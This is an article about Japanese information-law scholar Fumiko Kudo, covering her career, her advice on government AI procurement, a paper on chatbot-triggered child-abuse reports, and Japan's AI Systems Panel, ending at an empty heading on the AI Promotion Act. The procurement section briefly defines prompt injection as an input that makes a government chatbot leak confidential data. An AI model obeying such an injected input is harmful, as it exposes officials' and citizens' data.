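# Fumiko Kudo: Career and Work on AI Law and Governance in Japan

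## Kudo's career and legal writing

Fumiko Kudo (工藤郁子) is a Japanese researcher in information law, the field that covers data, communications and computing. She is a Specially Appointed Associate Professor at the University of Osaka, and most of her documented work is closely related to policy. The OECD's profile page, *Fumiko Kudo*, lists data and AI governance as her research focus and credits her with "a key role in shaping AI policy" through advice to government and corporate bodies. Such profiles usually rely on information from their subjects, so her committee seats are better evidence of her influence. The most consequential is on the Cabinet Office panel whose recommendations laid the groundwork for Japan's 2025 AI law. She has also worked on how governments buy AI and how companies report its risks.

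AI governance means the laws, guidelines, standards and organisational practices that steer how people build and use AI. Lawyers divide these tools into hard law, which is binding and which authorities can enforce, and soft law, which shapes conduct without legal penalty. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is hard law, but it is close to soft law because it sets no penalties. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）* (2025), which explains the draft bill to the government's legal vetting office, goes article by article through the responsibilities of the state, local governments, research bodies, businesses that use AI, and the public. The governance guidelines of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) are soft law. They advise companies on putting ethical principles for AI into practice, but companies don't have to follow them.

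The other recurring term in Kudo's career is ELSI, short for ethical, legal and social issues. Osaka University's D3 Center, a digital research unit, defines it as every non-technical problem that can arise when people develop a new technology and bring it into society. The center's researchers want to develop "social technology", meaning the rules and procedures for dealing with such problems, alongside the science rather than after it.

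### Career

Kudo has a law degree. A 2025 handbook on company reporting under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative, lists her with the letters J.D., the usual English abbreviation for a professional law degree. Neither her OECD profile nor the introductions in her own slides name the university that awarded it.

A post at the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, a think tank, also remains unconfirmed. No supporting page from the foundation or entry in researchmap, Japan's national database of researchers, has been found. The foundation's *研究内容のご紹介*, a guide to its research programmes as of July 2023, names the researchers on each programme and does not include Kudo, though this does not rule out an earlier or later connection.

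The earliest dated record of Kudo's career is a talk she gave in early 2022 to a METI study group on how to apply AI principles. Her slides, *AI原則と公共調達* ("AI Principles and Public Procurement"), list her main post as project strategy lead at the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Japan (C4IR Japan). She was also a visiting researcher at the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives, an expert member of the Japan Deep Learning Association, and an invited faculty member at the Osaka centre where she now works. The slides give no starting dates for any of these positions.

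The World Economic Forum is the Swiss-based organisation that runs the annual meeting in Davos. The stated purpose of its Japanese centre was to open policymaking to outside ideas, close gaps in governance and make different countries' policies compatible. Eight companies backed it as partners, including Toyota, NEC and Takeda, and another twelve took part in projects. Much of the staff was on loan, and Kudo's team chart lists fellows from the partner companies, the finance, foreign, agriculture and transport ministries, and the Financial Services Agency. This mix gives a centre practical knowledge and direct contact with government. It also lets companies help draft proposals for rules that may later apply to them, a tension present in any body of this type.

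The Forum's AI programme had eleven projects at that point, sorted by maturity from early scoping to full scale. Only the one on public procurement had reached full scale. The project on facial recognition moved from principle to procedure, with a general framework in March 2020 and a version for passengers boarding aircraft that December. Narita International Airport and NEC helped to design the second version and test its self-assessment questionnaire. The Forum had also worked with Singapore's government to build a model framework for AI governance, launched at Davos in January 2019, which set out the values to protect and the means of protecting them. Kudo's personal role in these projects is not clear from the slides, but the work she was presenting to Japanese officials consisted of checklists, toolkits and trials, with little call for new statutes.

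She moved to Osaka at some point in the next three years. The earliest dated evidence is her slides for the Cabinet Office panel of 26 December 2024, *「政府によるAIの適正な調達と利用」に関する政策動向* ("Policy Trends on the Government's Proper Procurement and Use of AI") (Kudo, 2024), which she signed as Specially Appointed Associate Professor. In Japanese universities, "specially appointed" normally means a fixed-term post. The Osaka centre's staff page, *Divisional Director/Center Staff*, listed her under the same title on 7 January 2026, with information law and public policy as her fields. The most recent evidence is *AI for Scienceの政策動向* ("Policy Trends in AI for Science") (Kudo, 2026), from a seminar at Tohoku University on 21 July 2026, in which she again gave the Osaka post.

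Her employer there is the Research Center on Ethical, Legal and Social Issues, which has divisions for general research, practice and collaboration. Kudo works in the practice division under Atsuo Kishimoto, a specialist in risk research. Lawyers are a minority in the division, and her colleagues include philosophers, sociologists of science and a fellow from NEC who works on face recognition. Although the centre is part of a university, it works with companies, as C4IR Japan did. Its *Co-Creation Research Projects* include a study with NTT's Social Informatics Laboratories on privacy impact assessment, running since July 2024, and one with Mitsubishi Electric on the risks of particular uses of generative AI, running since May 2024.

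Japan chaired the G7 in 2023, and according to her OECD profile, Kudo organised the "Digital Transformation Summit", an official G7 event for government and business. Also according to the profile, the G7's digital and technology ministers cited the summit in their declaration. The profile does not quote the passage, which could be anything from a line of thanks to the adoption of a proposal, so the claim shows that the event had official standing but not whether it influenced policy. No second source for her role has been found.

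In her July 2026 slides, Kudo also listed her committee work. Besides the Cabinet Office panel, she named the patent system subcommittee of METI's Industrial Structure Council and an education ministry working group on the research data that AI-driven science needs. The only foreign entry is a working group on the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that helps developers of large models comply with the EU's AI Act. Few specialists work on all three of patents, research data and model safety. Kudo gave no terms of office, and some of these bodies may have finished their work.

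### Books and papers

Kudo's legal scholarship in book form consists of contributions to collective volumes. Two deal directly with AI law: *AIと憲法* ("AI and the Constitution"), edited by Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, and *ロボット・AIと法* ("Robots, AI and the Law"), edited by Masao Yanaga and George Shishido. In 2026 she added a third title, *尊厳とAI・ロボット* ("Dignity and AI/Robots"). She also contributed to the official textbook for the Japan Deep Learning Association's "G" examination, which tests general knowledge of the technology.

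According to the preface to the robots volume on the site of its publisher, Yuhikaku, lawmakers wrote the existing rules without expecting robots and AI to spread as they have, and leaving those rules unchanged could produce bad results for individuals and society. The contributors therefore examine each field of law in turn, describing its current state and how it may develop. It is unclear which chapters Kudo wrote in this book and the constitutional one, as her profiles and slides only name the volumes. Neither the preface nor the titles can therefore be taken as her own argument.

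Most of her recent papers appeared in ELSI NOTE, the Osaka centre's series of short working papers. The centre lists two from 2025. One is a study, with several co-authors, of educational work by Mercari, the online marketplace company. The other is a review, with Kishimoto, of media coverage of AI tools for assessing child abuse. The review covered two cases, one in Mie Prefecture and one at the national Children and Families Agency. Kudo later quoted its main finding that blame had shifted onto the AI as a "scapegoat", while the responsibility of the people making the judgments drew less attention.

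Kudo returned to child protection on her own in May 2026, prompted by a case in which, according to press reports, a chatbot had directed a young person to a child guidance centre, the public office that handles suspected abuse. The centre called the police. An arrest, national news coverage and online abuse followed within days, none of which the person who had asked for advice had expected. In *AI相談・通報・事件報道をめぐる論点整理* (her English title is "From Private Trouble to Public Case"), Kudo (2026) noted that the facts were still unsettled and used the case to examine each step in this sequence.

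Kudo writes that chatbots can bring victims of domestic violence to help earlier. Victims often blame themselves and hesitate to tell anyone, and a chatbot is anonymous and takes little courage to approach. But easier access can also leave them with less control over what happens next. Kudo proposes that the chatbot explain the consequences in stages, rather than simply warn users that a call may lead to the police. It would say enough at the start to be honest, and more as the person becomes safer. She argues that people have a right to know the consequences, but that someone in crisis who is met with too many warnings may not call at all.

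The paper centers on a trade-off between two errors. A false negative occurs when officials fail to step in where the danger is real, perhaps because the victim insists that nothing is wrong. A false positive occurs when they treat a less urgent case as dangerous and set off social punishment. Kudo gives priority to avoiding false negatives at the first response, because death or lasting trauma cannot be undone and a victim's denial may come from fear or dependence. Once the person is safe, the balance changes, and officials should check the facts, ask what the person wants, explain what they have done and offer psychological care. Otherwise people who sought help may conclude that they destroyed their own family, and others who hear of it may stay silent.

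Kudo accepts that the arrest was a matter of public interest, and she does not want the press to report less on arrests, because secret arrests would make it harder to check the police. She objects to unconfirmed details circulating in a form that invites abuse. She asks news organisations to correct their first reports when later facts contradict them, and she wants the public to learn that an arrest is not a conviction.

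Kudo's reasoning is careful, but part of it depends on how many people a warning would deter. She presents this deterrent effect as a risk but neither measures it nor cites a study of it. If the effect were small, the case for holding back information at the start would weaken considerably, given her premise that users have a right to it. Kudo, a legal scholar, also argues for shifting attention away from the technology. Most of her recommendations concern child guidance centres, police, journalists and social media users, and only the staged explanation concerns the chatbot.

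Kudo took a similar approach to research policy in her July 2026 lecture at Tohoku University. In its new basic plan for science and technology, adopted in March 2026, Japan's government promised that AI would free researchers for creative work and produce a steady flow of reliable results. Kudo showed both promises on a slide with question marks added.

Her evidence came mostly from machine learning, where researchers took up the tools early. At ICLR 2026, a leading conference in the field, a detection exercise classified 21% of the peer reviews, about 15,900, as entirely AI-generated. At NeurIPS 2025, another machine learning conference, 53 accepted papers contained a total of 100 invented references, although three to five reviewers had read each paper. She also warned of a slower danger, that AI models learn from existing citation patterns and so tend to favour famous authors and overlook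 unusual work. Funders who rely on these models let them partly decide what counts as important. She illustrated this with a diagram, which she labelled provisional, in which biased AI extends human knowledge in a skewed direction. The conference figures show strain on peer review in machine learning, but they are weaker evidence about chemistry or medicine, where publication habits differ.

In the lecture, Kudo also discussed longer-term crises, which she called crises of identity and of understanding. If AI drafts the papers, researchers may become managing editors of their own work, and she asked the audience whether that would be fun. The problem of understanding is older and harder. Scientists have long valued knowing why something happens, while a machine-learning system can predict correctly without giving a reason. Techniques for explaining such systems exist, but Kudo suggested that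 useful predictions might make people care less about explanations. She ended this part of the lecture with the philosopher Makoto Kureha's argument that societies built the institutions of science on the assumption that humans would do the work, and should rebuild them if AI undermines that assumption.

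## Government purchasing as a way to apply AI principles

Kudo has twice urged Japanese officials to apply AI principles through government procurement. She did so in her early 2022 talk to METI's study group, while at C4IR Japan, and again in December 2024 before the Cabinet Office's AI Systems Panel. By then the prime minister had made the government's own purchase and use of AI one of four principles for the panel's work.

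### How a purchase can act as soft law

A ministry that wants AI companies to explain how their systems reach decisions could seek a law, publish guidance for the industry, or write the requirement into a request for proposal (RFP), the document in which a public buyer states its needs and conditions to possible suppliers. No company has to bid, but any company that wants the contract has to meet the condition. In her 2022 slides, Kudo classed such specifications as soft law with some force as rules of conduct, distinct from direct regulation and from guidelines addressed to companies. She suggested that they carry only limited weight in court.

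Governments can influence the market because they buy so much. Both sets of slides put public procurement at roughly 10–15% of GDP and note that spending on IT systems is growing. Kudo wanted governments to use this purchasing power to send an ethical and social "signal" to the market. The World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement Guidelines* go further, predicting that the standards governments set for ethics and risk management will probably spread to other sectors.

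The GDP figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because it covers everything governments buy, including roads and medicines. A government's influence over a supplier depends on its share of that supplier's sales. A company that builds a system for one ministry will accept almost any reasonable condition, while the developer of a chatbot used around the world may not change it for a Japanese ministry. Kudo's wording became more cautious over time. In 2022 she wrote that specifications function as soft law, but by December 2024 she wrote of an "expectation" that RFPs and evaluation schemes would do so. Her example of an evaluation scheme was ISMAP, the Japanese government's security assessment for cloud services, which produces a list that ministries normally choose from.

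Kudo also gave a technical reason for changing how governments buy. Under the conventional model, one supplier delivers everything from the servers to the application, in a fixed sequence of stages. AI systems keep changing, and they often exchange data with systems that other organisations run. She argued that buyers therefore need to divide responsibility clearly enough to order parts from different suppliers, and that they need to revise the work as it proceeds.

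### The Forum's ten guidelines

Kudo based her discussion of an RFP's content on ten guidelines from the World Economic Forum. She does not claim in her slides to have drafted them. The Forum began the project in November 2018 and published a white paper, *AI Government Procurement Guidelines*, in September 2019. In June 2020, it published the fuller version that Kudo presented, with a workbook for purchasing officers and a report on a pilot with the British government.

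The guidelines start with how to define the problem. A buyer should describe what it wants to solve rather than specify the solution in detail. It should favour agile development, in which suppliers build in short cycles and adjust as they learn. It should also link the purchase to national AI strategy, share knowledge with other agencies, and research the relevant laws and write them into the RFP, with attention to privacy and trade secrets.

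Officials should also assess risks early, while they are still estimating costs. They should consider whether another technology would meet the need, and later judge whether each bid addresses the risks they found. The request for proposals should state that public benefit is a criterion.

Two guidelines concern data. Before buying, officials should check whether the necessary data are available and properly governed, decide whether and how to share them with the supplier, and secure access to any data the supplier uses or produces. They should also ask whether the intended use is fair. Bidders should explain how they will handle the data's known limitations and any they have missed.

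The buyer needs a team drawn from several fields and should require the supplier to have one too. For accountability, the guidelines call for decisions that are as transparent as possible and for systems that can work with other systems, which makes them easier to examine.

The remaining advice covers the period after the contract is signed. Officials should plan for the system's whole lifespan and have the supplier train staff so that non-specialists can run it. To avoid vendor lock-in, where changing supplier becomes too costly or difficult, they should talk to a wide range of suppliers early and often, and insist on compatible systems and open licence terms.

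Much of this is good practice for any large IT purchase. The advice on risk, fairness and explanation is more specific to AI, and it is hard for buyers to follow. An office needs someone who knows what the data contain before it can question a bidder about flaws in them.

### What practitioners told her

C4IR Japan held two workshops on the subject with practitioners in December 2021. The first, on 9 December, was an international webinar whose speakers included two Digital Agency officials, a digital manager from Britain's driver and vehicle agency, and specialists working in Canada and Brazil. The second, on 11 December, was held in Japanese with ministries, local governments, large IT companies, start-ups and civic technology groups. The centre drew on both workshops in a proposal on procurement reform that it submitted to the Digital Agency in January 2022.

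After this account, Kudo showed a slide that read only "But...!" and then quoted unnamed practitioners. One felt AI was still in the distant future. Another said their office could not even buy ordinary IT systems properly, and a third said they were having trouble well before they reached problems such as algorithmic bias.

Practitioners first complained about the budget. The Constitution and the Public Finance Act tie spending to annual budgets, while software needs continuing work on a different timetable. Budget offices also treated cuts as achievements, though one practitioner remarked that anyone could cut IT spending by 30% by imposing a price cap. Contracts went to the lowest bidder, and some suppliers reportedly assumed they were safe once they had won the order. Japan has a bidding method that gives points for technical quality, but practitioners dismissed it as a stopgap.

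Rigid spending also caused trouble later. Development is uncertain, and an office that has committed its whole budget in advance has no money left to address problems found in testing. Evaluations often left out the cost of running a system over its whole life.

Kudo traced these habits to an idea of fairness in which officials follow fixed forms and budgets so that they cannot abuse their discretion. The Forum's approach makes this important goal harder to achieve. An official who judges bids on public benefit and frequently talks to suppliers has more room to favour a friend, and in 2024 Kudo listed collusion with particular companies as a risk. Looser purchasing rules therefore need stronger records and audits.

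The practitioners also disagreed with part of the Forum's advice. They said that offices worried so much about vendor lock-in that they neglected other goals, such as building up knowledge, keeping systems manageable and giving users a consistent experience. The quotations do not show how common these problems were, but they come from the people who would have to apply the guidelines. Kudo ended by praising METI's guidelines on AI governance, which overlap with the Forum's, and asking the ministry to follow them itself before expecting others to.

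### Risks and foreign models in 2024

Kudo addressed the AI Systems Panel after ChatGPT had changed what governments were buying, and she divided the risks into those from before and after generative AI. The earlier debate was about analytic systems that profile people, such as live facial recognition by police, immigration screening and the selection of children for nursery places, and the main dangers were surveillance, opaque decisions and discrimination. Generative AI brought chatbots, translation and code-writing, and shifted attention to false information and security. For example, a chatbot may give wrong health advice, or leak confidential data after a prompt injection, which is an input written to make it act in unintended ways.

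Some risks fall outside this division, such as a government depending too heavily on foreign services or adopting AI too late. Kudo recalled Japan's "digital defeat," a common phrase for the failure of its public IT systems to cope with the pandemic.

Her foreign examples show different ways to control a purchase. Canada began testing AI on immigration applications in 2018, and researchers at the University of Toronto warned of discrimination and loss of privacy. In 2019, a government directive required an algorithmic impact assessment for systems that support or replace officials' decisions. The department answers a questionnaire, and the score puts the system at one of four levels, with stronger safeguards at higher levels. The government publishes the results.

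Britain's 2021 Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard focuses on disclosure. Its first tier is for the public and covers what a tool is, how and why an agency uses it, and where to learn more. The second is for specialists and covers who is responsible, how the tool affects decisions, what data it uses and what risks it carries. When Kudo gave her talk, she described the standard as voluntary. A public record lets outsiders find problems but doesn't by itself stop an agency from buying a bad system. The Canadian assessment is better placed to do that.

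California's 2024 guidelines distinguish intentional purchases, where an agency sets out to buy a generative AI product, from incidental ones, where generative AI comes as part of something else. Either approach could miss an incidental purchase, such as a call-centre service whose contractor turns out to use a chatbot to draft replies. The state also requires agencies to name and train staff to monitor generative AI products.

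Kudo concluded that Japan had responded fairly early to security risks but still needed rules for handling incidents and rules for responsible use built around concrete cases. She also suggested an overall design for strategic procurement, in AI and other fields, that would use public purchasing to serve wider policy goals. The European Union, Britain, the United States and South Korea had schemes for buying innovation at different stages, from prototypes to the first large order. Japan's Accounting Act set out purchasing procedures but had no comparable provisions for promoting innovation. Kudo wanted a system that included reporting and audit.

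### An illustration: nursery places

Kudo listed nursery admissions as a use of analytic AI but did not work through an example. In a hypothetical city, officials spend weeks each winter ranking families by need and matching them to nurseries, and they want software to do the matching.

Their RFP would begin with the need to match families faster, keep siblings together and apply the published criteria consistently. It would not require machine learning, since a conventional matching program might work as well and be easier to explain. Before inviting bids, the officials would complete a questionnaire like Canada's. A parent who loses a nursery place can also lose a job, so the officials might decide that a person must review every refusal. They would also examine their old records. If staff had tended to doubt the working hours that self-employed parents reported, a model trained on those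 decisions could reproduce that bias. Each bidder would have to explain how it would detect this.

A childcare officer, a lawyer and a data specialist would then score the bids on price, staff training and the city's right to move its data to another supplier, among other things. The contract would also have to give the city enough information to explain the result to each unsuccessful family. Susumu Hirano, a Chuo University professor on the panel, argued in a memo filed with Kudo's slides that public bodies owe people due process when they use AI to make decisions against them, so contracts may need to require disclosure from vendors, balanced against trade secrets. One of the memo's examples was a US case in which a Houston school district had not explained the algorithmic scores behind teachers' dismissals.

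Before launch, the city would run the system on the previous year's applications and investigate every difference from the staff's allocation. It would publish a short record for parents and a technical one for specialists, as in Britain. After launch, a named official would check each round for unusual patterns of refusal, log complaints and have the power to return to manual matching. If the supplier later added a chatbot to answer parents' questions, this would be an incidental purchase in California's sense, and the city would also have to check for false answers and data leaks. All of this costs money every year, so the practitioners' complaints about annual budgets and lowest-price bidding would apply.

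### Procurement as industrial policy

Businesses represented on the panel had a different aim for government purchasing, which was to support Japanese AI technology. Miho Naganuma of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, presented members' answers to a survey from August and September 2024, which were not a formal Keidanren position. These members called government procurement indispensable for maintaining Japan's capacity for AI research and development. They argued that buying Japanese technology would reduce dependence on other countries and secure a stable supply.

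The two positions overlap. Kudo listed dependence on foreign services as a risk and wanted procurement to encourage innovation, while the companies asked for clear responsibility, transparent decisions and purchasing standards they could consult. But Kudo's presentation was mostly about what a buyer should demand of an AI system, and the companies put more weight on who supplies it. These aims can conflict when, for example, a foreign system explains its results better than a domestic one. The buyer then has to decide how much explanation to give up to support local industry. The Forum's guideline on fair competition suggests choosing the foreign system, though a government worried about losing access to foreign services could reasonably choose the domestic one.

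### What the government has adopted

Japan issued its first detailed rules on buying generative AI on 27 May 2025, five months after Kudo's talk. They covered systems that generate text. A revision, the Digital Agency's *The Guideline for Japanese Government's Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026), followed on 12 June 2026, and most of it took effect on 1 September. Version 2.0 also covers voice input and the generation of images and speech. Ministries must follow it, except for systems that handle secrets or other sensitive security information. The government planned to make its own generative AI system, Gennai, available to more than 100,000 officials from May 2026.

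The guideline relies on the mechanism that Kudo described. It tells officials to secure suppliers' compliance through tenders, contracts and supervision, and does not address suppliers directly. A procurement checklist contains 33 requirements, some standard and others optional or dependent on the case. The first is that a bidder can declare that it understands and follows the common principles in the government's AI guidelines for business. Those guidelines are voluntary, but a company that ignores them may now lose a government contract.

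The government has less leverage when an office uses a public cloud service by accepting the provider's standard terms, because the office has no contract in which to set its own conditions. Under the rules, officials may not, in principle, enter confidential information into such services, and they must consider negotiating a separate contract if they need further safeguards.

The guideline partly matches what Kudo recommended for specific uses of AI. Each ministry has a chief AI officer, who judges the risk of a proposed use with a short form covering how much harm an error could do, who will use the system and whether officials will check its output. An automatic email reply that nobody reviews counts as high risk, while a search tool that guides registered users to the right government service can count as low risk. The officer reports probable high-risk projects to an advisory board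 of outside experts and officials. The process resembles Canada's assessment but is simpler, with two risk levels instead of four, and the guideline does not require ministries to publish the results.

The match is closer on handling incidents. Chief AI officers must prepare procedures for cases such as discriminatory output or false information that harms someone. They report to the board when a case occurs and again after dealing with it, so other ministries can learn from it. The guideline also tells officials to consider contract terms that require suppliers to provide data and accept audits.

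The guideline also addresses several of the Forum's concerns. Suppliers should identify the model and version they use, and design systems so that the government can move to another vendor. Bidders can earn extra points if users can export their chat histories. For start-ups, officials are to apply an existing evaluation scheme and consider using the Digital Marketplace, an online catalogue of cloud software. One of the guideline's aims is the growth of Japan's AI industry. Bidders can also earn points for output suited to Japanese language and culture, but none of the 33 requirements concerns a supplier's nationality. These measures fall well short of the overall design for strategic procurement that Kudo proposed.

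The rules' largest gap is in the older risks on her list. They apply only to generative AI, so they don't cover a conventional system that ranks families for nursery places. They also don't bind cities, although the government hopes local authorities will consult them. Many of the decisions that first raised concerns about profiling are therefore not covered, even where a mistake could do more harm than an error in an AI-drafted email.

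The resemblance does not show that Kudo caused any of this. Officials had other models to draw on, and the board's secretariat prepared its own comparison with foreign governments' purchasing rules in March 2026. Kudo is also not listed as attending the board's January and March meetings, where members discussed the revision, in the Digital Agency's summaries, *第2回先進的AI利活用アドバイザリーボード* (2026) and *第3回先進的AI利活用アドバイザリーボード* (2026).

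## Advice on Japan's AI legislation

Kudo prepared her 2024 slides on government purchasing as a member of the AI Systems Panel (AI制度研究会). Japan had relied on guidelines for AI until then, and the panel's main task was to advise on whether the country needed a law and how much that law should require of companies.

### The panel and its brief

The government set up the panel in July 2024 under the AI Strategy Council, an existing group of outside experts. The council came under a body of all cabinet ministers, chaired by the chief cabinet secretary. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, chaired both the council and the panel. The deputy chair was Akiko Murakami, head of Japan's AI Safety Institute, which works on methods for testing AI systems.

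The panel was close to the companies that any new law would affect. The official list has fourteen members, including law professors, practising lawyers and Kudo. Five came from companies or business associations, including Fujitsu, NTT and Keidanren, and one from an association of consumer advisers. Matsuo also headed the Japan Deep Learning Association, an industry group. The association's managing director sat on the panel, and Kudo had been one of its expert members.

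The study group first met on 2 August 2024, at the prime minister's office. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), Prime Minister Fumio Kishida closed the meeting with four principles. First, Japan should reconcile innovation with safety, keeping guidelines as the base and matching measures to the size of the risk. Second, its rules should be flexible enough for fast changes in technology and business. Third, they should follow international guidance and work alongside other countries' rules. Kudo's slides addressed the fourth principle, on government purchasing.

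Kishida left open whether there would be a law, but Jiji Press (2024), in *AI法規制で初会合*, described the panel's task as considering legal regulation of companies that develop generative AI. The law that followed contains very little such regulation.

### Kudo's signed opinion

Kudo submitted a one-page opinion to the first meeting. It is her only known signed text on the legislation.

Kudo started from the distribution of power. She wanted a society in which individuals use AI to obtain what they value and to act on their values, rather than one where AI and companies dominate individuals and states, or one where the state dominates individuals through AI and companies. She therefore wanted the panel to check whether current Japanese law secured basic principles such as the rule of law, human rights, due process and fairness. She thought that it often did, and that ministries were making steady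 progress on specific problems. She suggested that the panel could look across the whole government for risks that needed urgent attention and for problems that no ministry was handling.

She also cautioned that the "risk-based approach", in which rules become stricter as the risk rises, was a method rather than an answer in itself, and she asked for more discussion of what the rules were for. She thought that gathering detailed views from many groups in public was worth the time and effort it would take.

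Kudo's second point was that Japan should accept the differences between countries' laws and build "bridges" between their systems. Other countries' laws were growing in number and were not always compatible. She considered the differences natural, since economies, societies and cultures vary.

Kudo's third point was about how much detail to put in a statute. If the panel concluded that large language models or general-purpose models needed new rules, the law would have to define those models. A definition tied too closely to current technology could leave the law with nothing to regulate a few years later, so legislators could leave details to government orders or technical standards. But Kudo added that the statute itself should stay fairly detailed, to direct what officials wrote later and keep them democratically accountable.

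Suppose a law required developers to report serious incidents. If parliament had decided what counted as serious and why it wanted the reports, a ministry could safely set the deadline and update the list of models. If the law only told developers to follow the ministry's orders, officials would be making the policy themselves.

Kudo does not say in her opinion whether Japan should impose such a duty. All her comments on general-purpose models apply only if the panel decided that new rules were necessary. Supporters of either guidelines or binding duties could have accepted most of the opinion.

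Her spoken contributions are harder to identify because the minutes, which list her at the first meeting and the third to seventh, do not attach members' names to their remarks. One remark on 2 August makes the three points of her paper in the same order, and adds that the law could require a review every few years. The match is close, but without a name the review proposal cannot safely be attributed to her. In another remark, a member urged the panel to take up public procurement, which they described as lying between hard and soft law. Kudo had told METI something similar in 2022, but Kishida had just made government purchasing one of his principles, so any member might have raised it.

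### Existing laws or new duties

The panel heard fifteen witnesses at three hearings in August and September 2024. Most of the companies wanted Japan to rely on existing laws, supplemented by guidelines. Naohiro Furukawa, a lawyer at the AI company ABEJA, argued for this approach at the September 10 hearing, saying that nobody can judge an AI system's risk without knowing its use. The same language model might write advertisements in one office and suggest drug doses in another. Health regulators already know what makes a dose dangerous, while a single rule for the model would have to suit both uses.

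Furukawa thought people wrongly believed Japan had no AI regulation because the government had not explained how existing laws applied to AI. He was also sceptical about making developers publish their safety tests. Companies had no agreed method for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, so readers could not compare the results.

Shuhei Fujimura of Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI developer, doubted that foreign companies would give Japan information related to national security, even if a law required it. Fujimura also opposed starting with strict rules and relaxing them later, arguing that a country that fell behind in AI would not catch up.

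The argument for binding duties was largely about giving the government information. At the first meeting, an unnamed member proposed that developers of AI models report on their risk management regularly and whenever a serious incident occurred. The government would monitor these developers continuously, while companies that only supplied or used AI would stay under sector laws and guidelines. The same member also wanted restraint in new legislation, so supporters of "hard law" and "soft law" were closer than those labels suggest.

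A developer knows how it trained and tested its model, while a bank or hospital that builds on the model usually does not. The financial and health authorities each see only their own sector, so if one flaw caused trouble in both, they might mistake it for two unrelated problems. Furukawa's argument about use does not address this, because the flaw would be in the model itself.

Guidelines also do little to constrain companies that choose to ignore them. One member recalled explaining Japan's AI guidelines to foreign businesses, which lost interest once they heard there were no penalties. The member acknowledged that the major companies complied, but still thought Japan should be able to compel disclosure.

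The most detailed proposal for binding rules came from Haruki Kojima of Microsoft Japan at a hearing on 12 September, recorded in the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024). Kojima supported a duty to notify the government of very high-risk models, defined by the amount of computing used to train them. Kojima also proposed licences for the companies that run the computing infrastructure, which could then check that their customers had notified the authorities. Microsoft is one of the largest of these companies, so the scheme would have given it a say over which developers could train such models.

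Other witnesses disagreed. Eunice Huang of Google wanted the government to improve existing laws and fill only the gaps that remained. When asked about AI far more intelligent than humans, Huang said research was at an early stage and experts had not agreed on what would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Osamu Sudo, a professor at Chuo University, thought Japan already needed to consider AGI because the EU and international bodies were doing so.

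NTT's Muneki Nemoto suggested starting with guidelines, collecting cases of actual harm and legislating where those cases showed a need. This suits fraud or copyright infringement, where each case does limited harm and evidence builds up. It works badly for rare disasters, because the first case may be the one the law should have prevented.

Hirano mainly asked ministries to enforce existing laws, an approach that can still be strict. In the memo that called for due process, Hirano also asked whether employers using AI in recruitment were complying with Japan's law on equal opportunity for men and women. Hirano cited research that found little scientific basis for software meant to read emotions from faces, and suggested considering limits on its use in schools and hiring. The EU had already banned most such uses.

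Hiroki Takamura, an expert on international AI standards, pointed out that Japan led nearly 30% of the 67 projects in the international committee on AI standards but had no link between standards and legislation comparable to Europe's. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards that fit the duties in EU law. Japan would need a similar link before a short AI law could safely leave its details to standards, as Kudo proposed.

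### The interim report

Members did not meet again for more than three months. The Cabinet Office's *第5回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024) confirms the date on Kudo's slides for the fifth meeting, 26 December 2024. That meeting ran from 8:30 to 9:30 a.m., and the sixth, held jointly with the Strategy Council, began at 10:00 the same morning. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), members approved the draft report without objection. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba then told ministers to prepare a bill.

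In the draft report, the panel largely favoured relying on existing laws. It recommended regulation only where the government could not expect voluntary efforts to work. One reason was that Japanese companies are cautious and might put off research or new services for fear of breaking a new rule. The panel also questioned thresholds based on computing power, because smaller models were becoming highly capable.

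In a KPMG survey of 17 countries that the panel cited, however, 77% of Japanese respondents wanted regulation. Only 13% thought that current rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country surveyed.

The panel did want a law to establish a central body that would direct AI policy and draw up a national strategy. The law would also give the government a legal basis for seeking information and cooperation from companies, including foreign ones, when studying AI use or investigating serious incidents. The government would write a guideline based on the Hiroshima AI Process for companies to follow voluntarily.

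This was a compromise with those who wanted binding duties, but it left out regular reports from model developers. The panel reasoned that naming a company's responsibilities in a law has some effect even without penalties. That is plausible for the cautious Japanese companies it described, but less so for the foreign businesses that had become less attentive. One member defended leaving out penalties as a first step, arguing that with them everyone would become absorbed in the details of each duty.

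Some of the report's wording is very close to Kudo's. In August she had written of basic principles "also confirmed in the Hiroshima AI Process", such as the rule of law and due process, and of the need for democratically accountable administration (民主的責任行政). The panel used nearly the same phrase, including that term, twice in its draft. This is the best evidence that her opinion influenced the report, though the secretariat that compiled it may have taken the language from elsewhere.

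Kudo had used the principles to ask whether the law protected people from AI, companies and the state, whereas the panel used them mainly to keep officials from acting arbitrarily or discouraging business when the government asks companies to cooperate.

A second resemblance is in a footnote on purchasing, which gives Canadian, Californian and EU examples that also appear in Kudo's December slides, the EU one in almost the same words. Both documents went to the same meeting, so they do not show who borrowed from whom.

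The panel also included a table of risks and the main laws that already applied to each. It wrote "none" beside two of them: harm, such as suicide, to people who become absorbed in conversations with AI, and AGI that humans can no longer control. No statement by Kudo on loss of control or on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) has been found.

The draft then went out for four weeks of public consultation and received 4,557 comments. About 2,000 individuals commented, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). About three-quarters of their comments concerned subjects such as false information and regulation. Thirty-eight companies and organisations sent 340 comments, many of them asking the government not to go too far with investigations or certification.

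Members approved the revised report on 4 February 2025, twelve days after the consultation closed. The secretariat had added laws on employment and suicide prevention to the risk table and mentioned mandatory labelling of AI-generated content as one possible response to false information. It told members that these changes did not affect the report's substance, so the individuals who wanted stronger rules had gained little.

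### The AI Promotion Act

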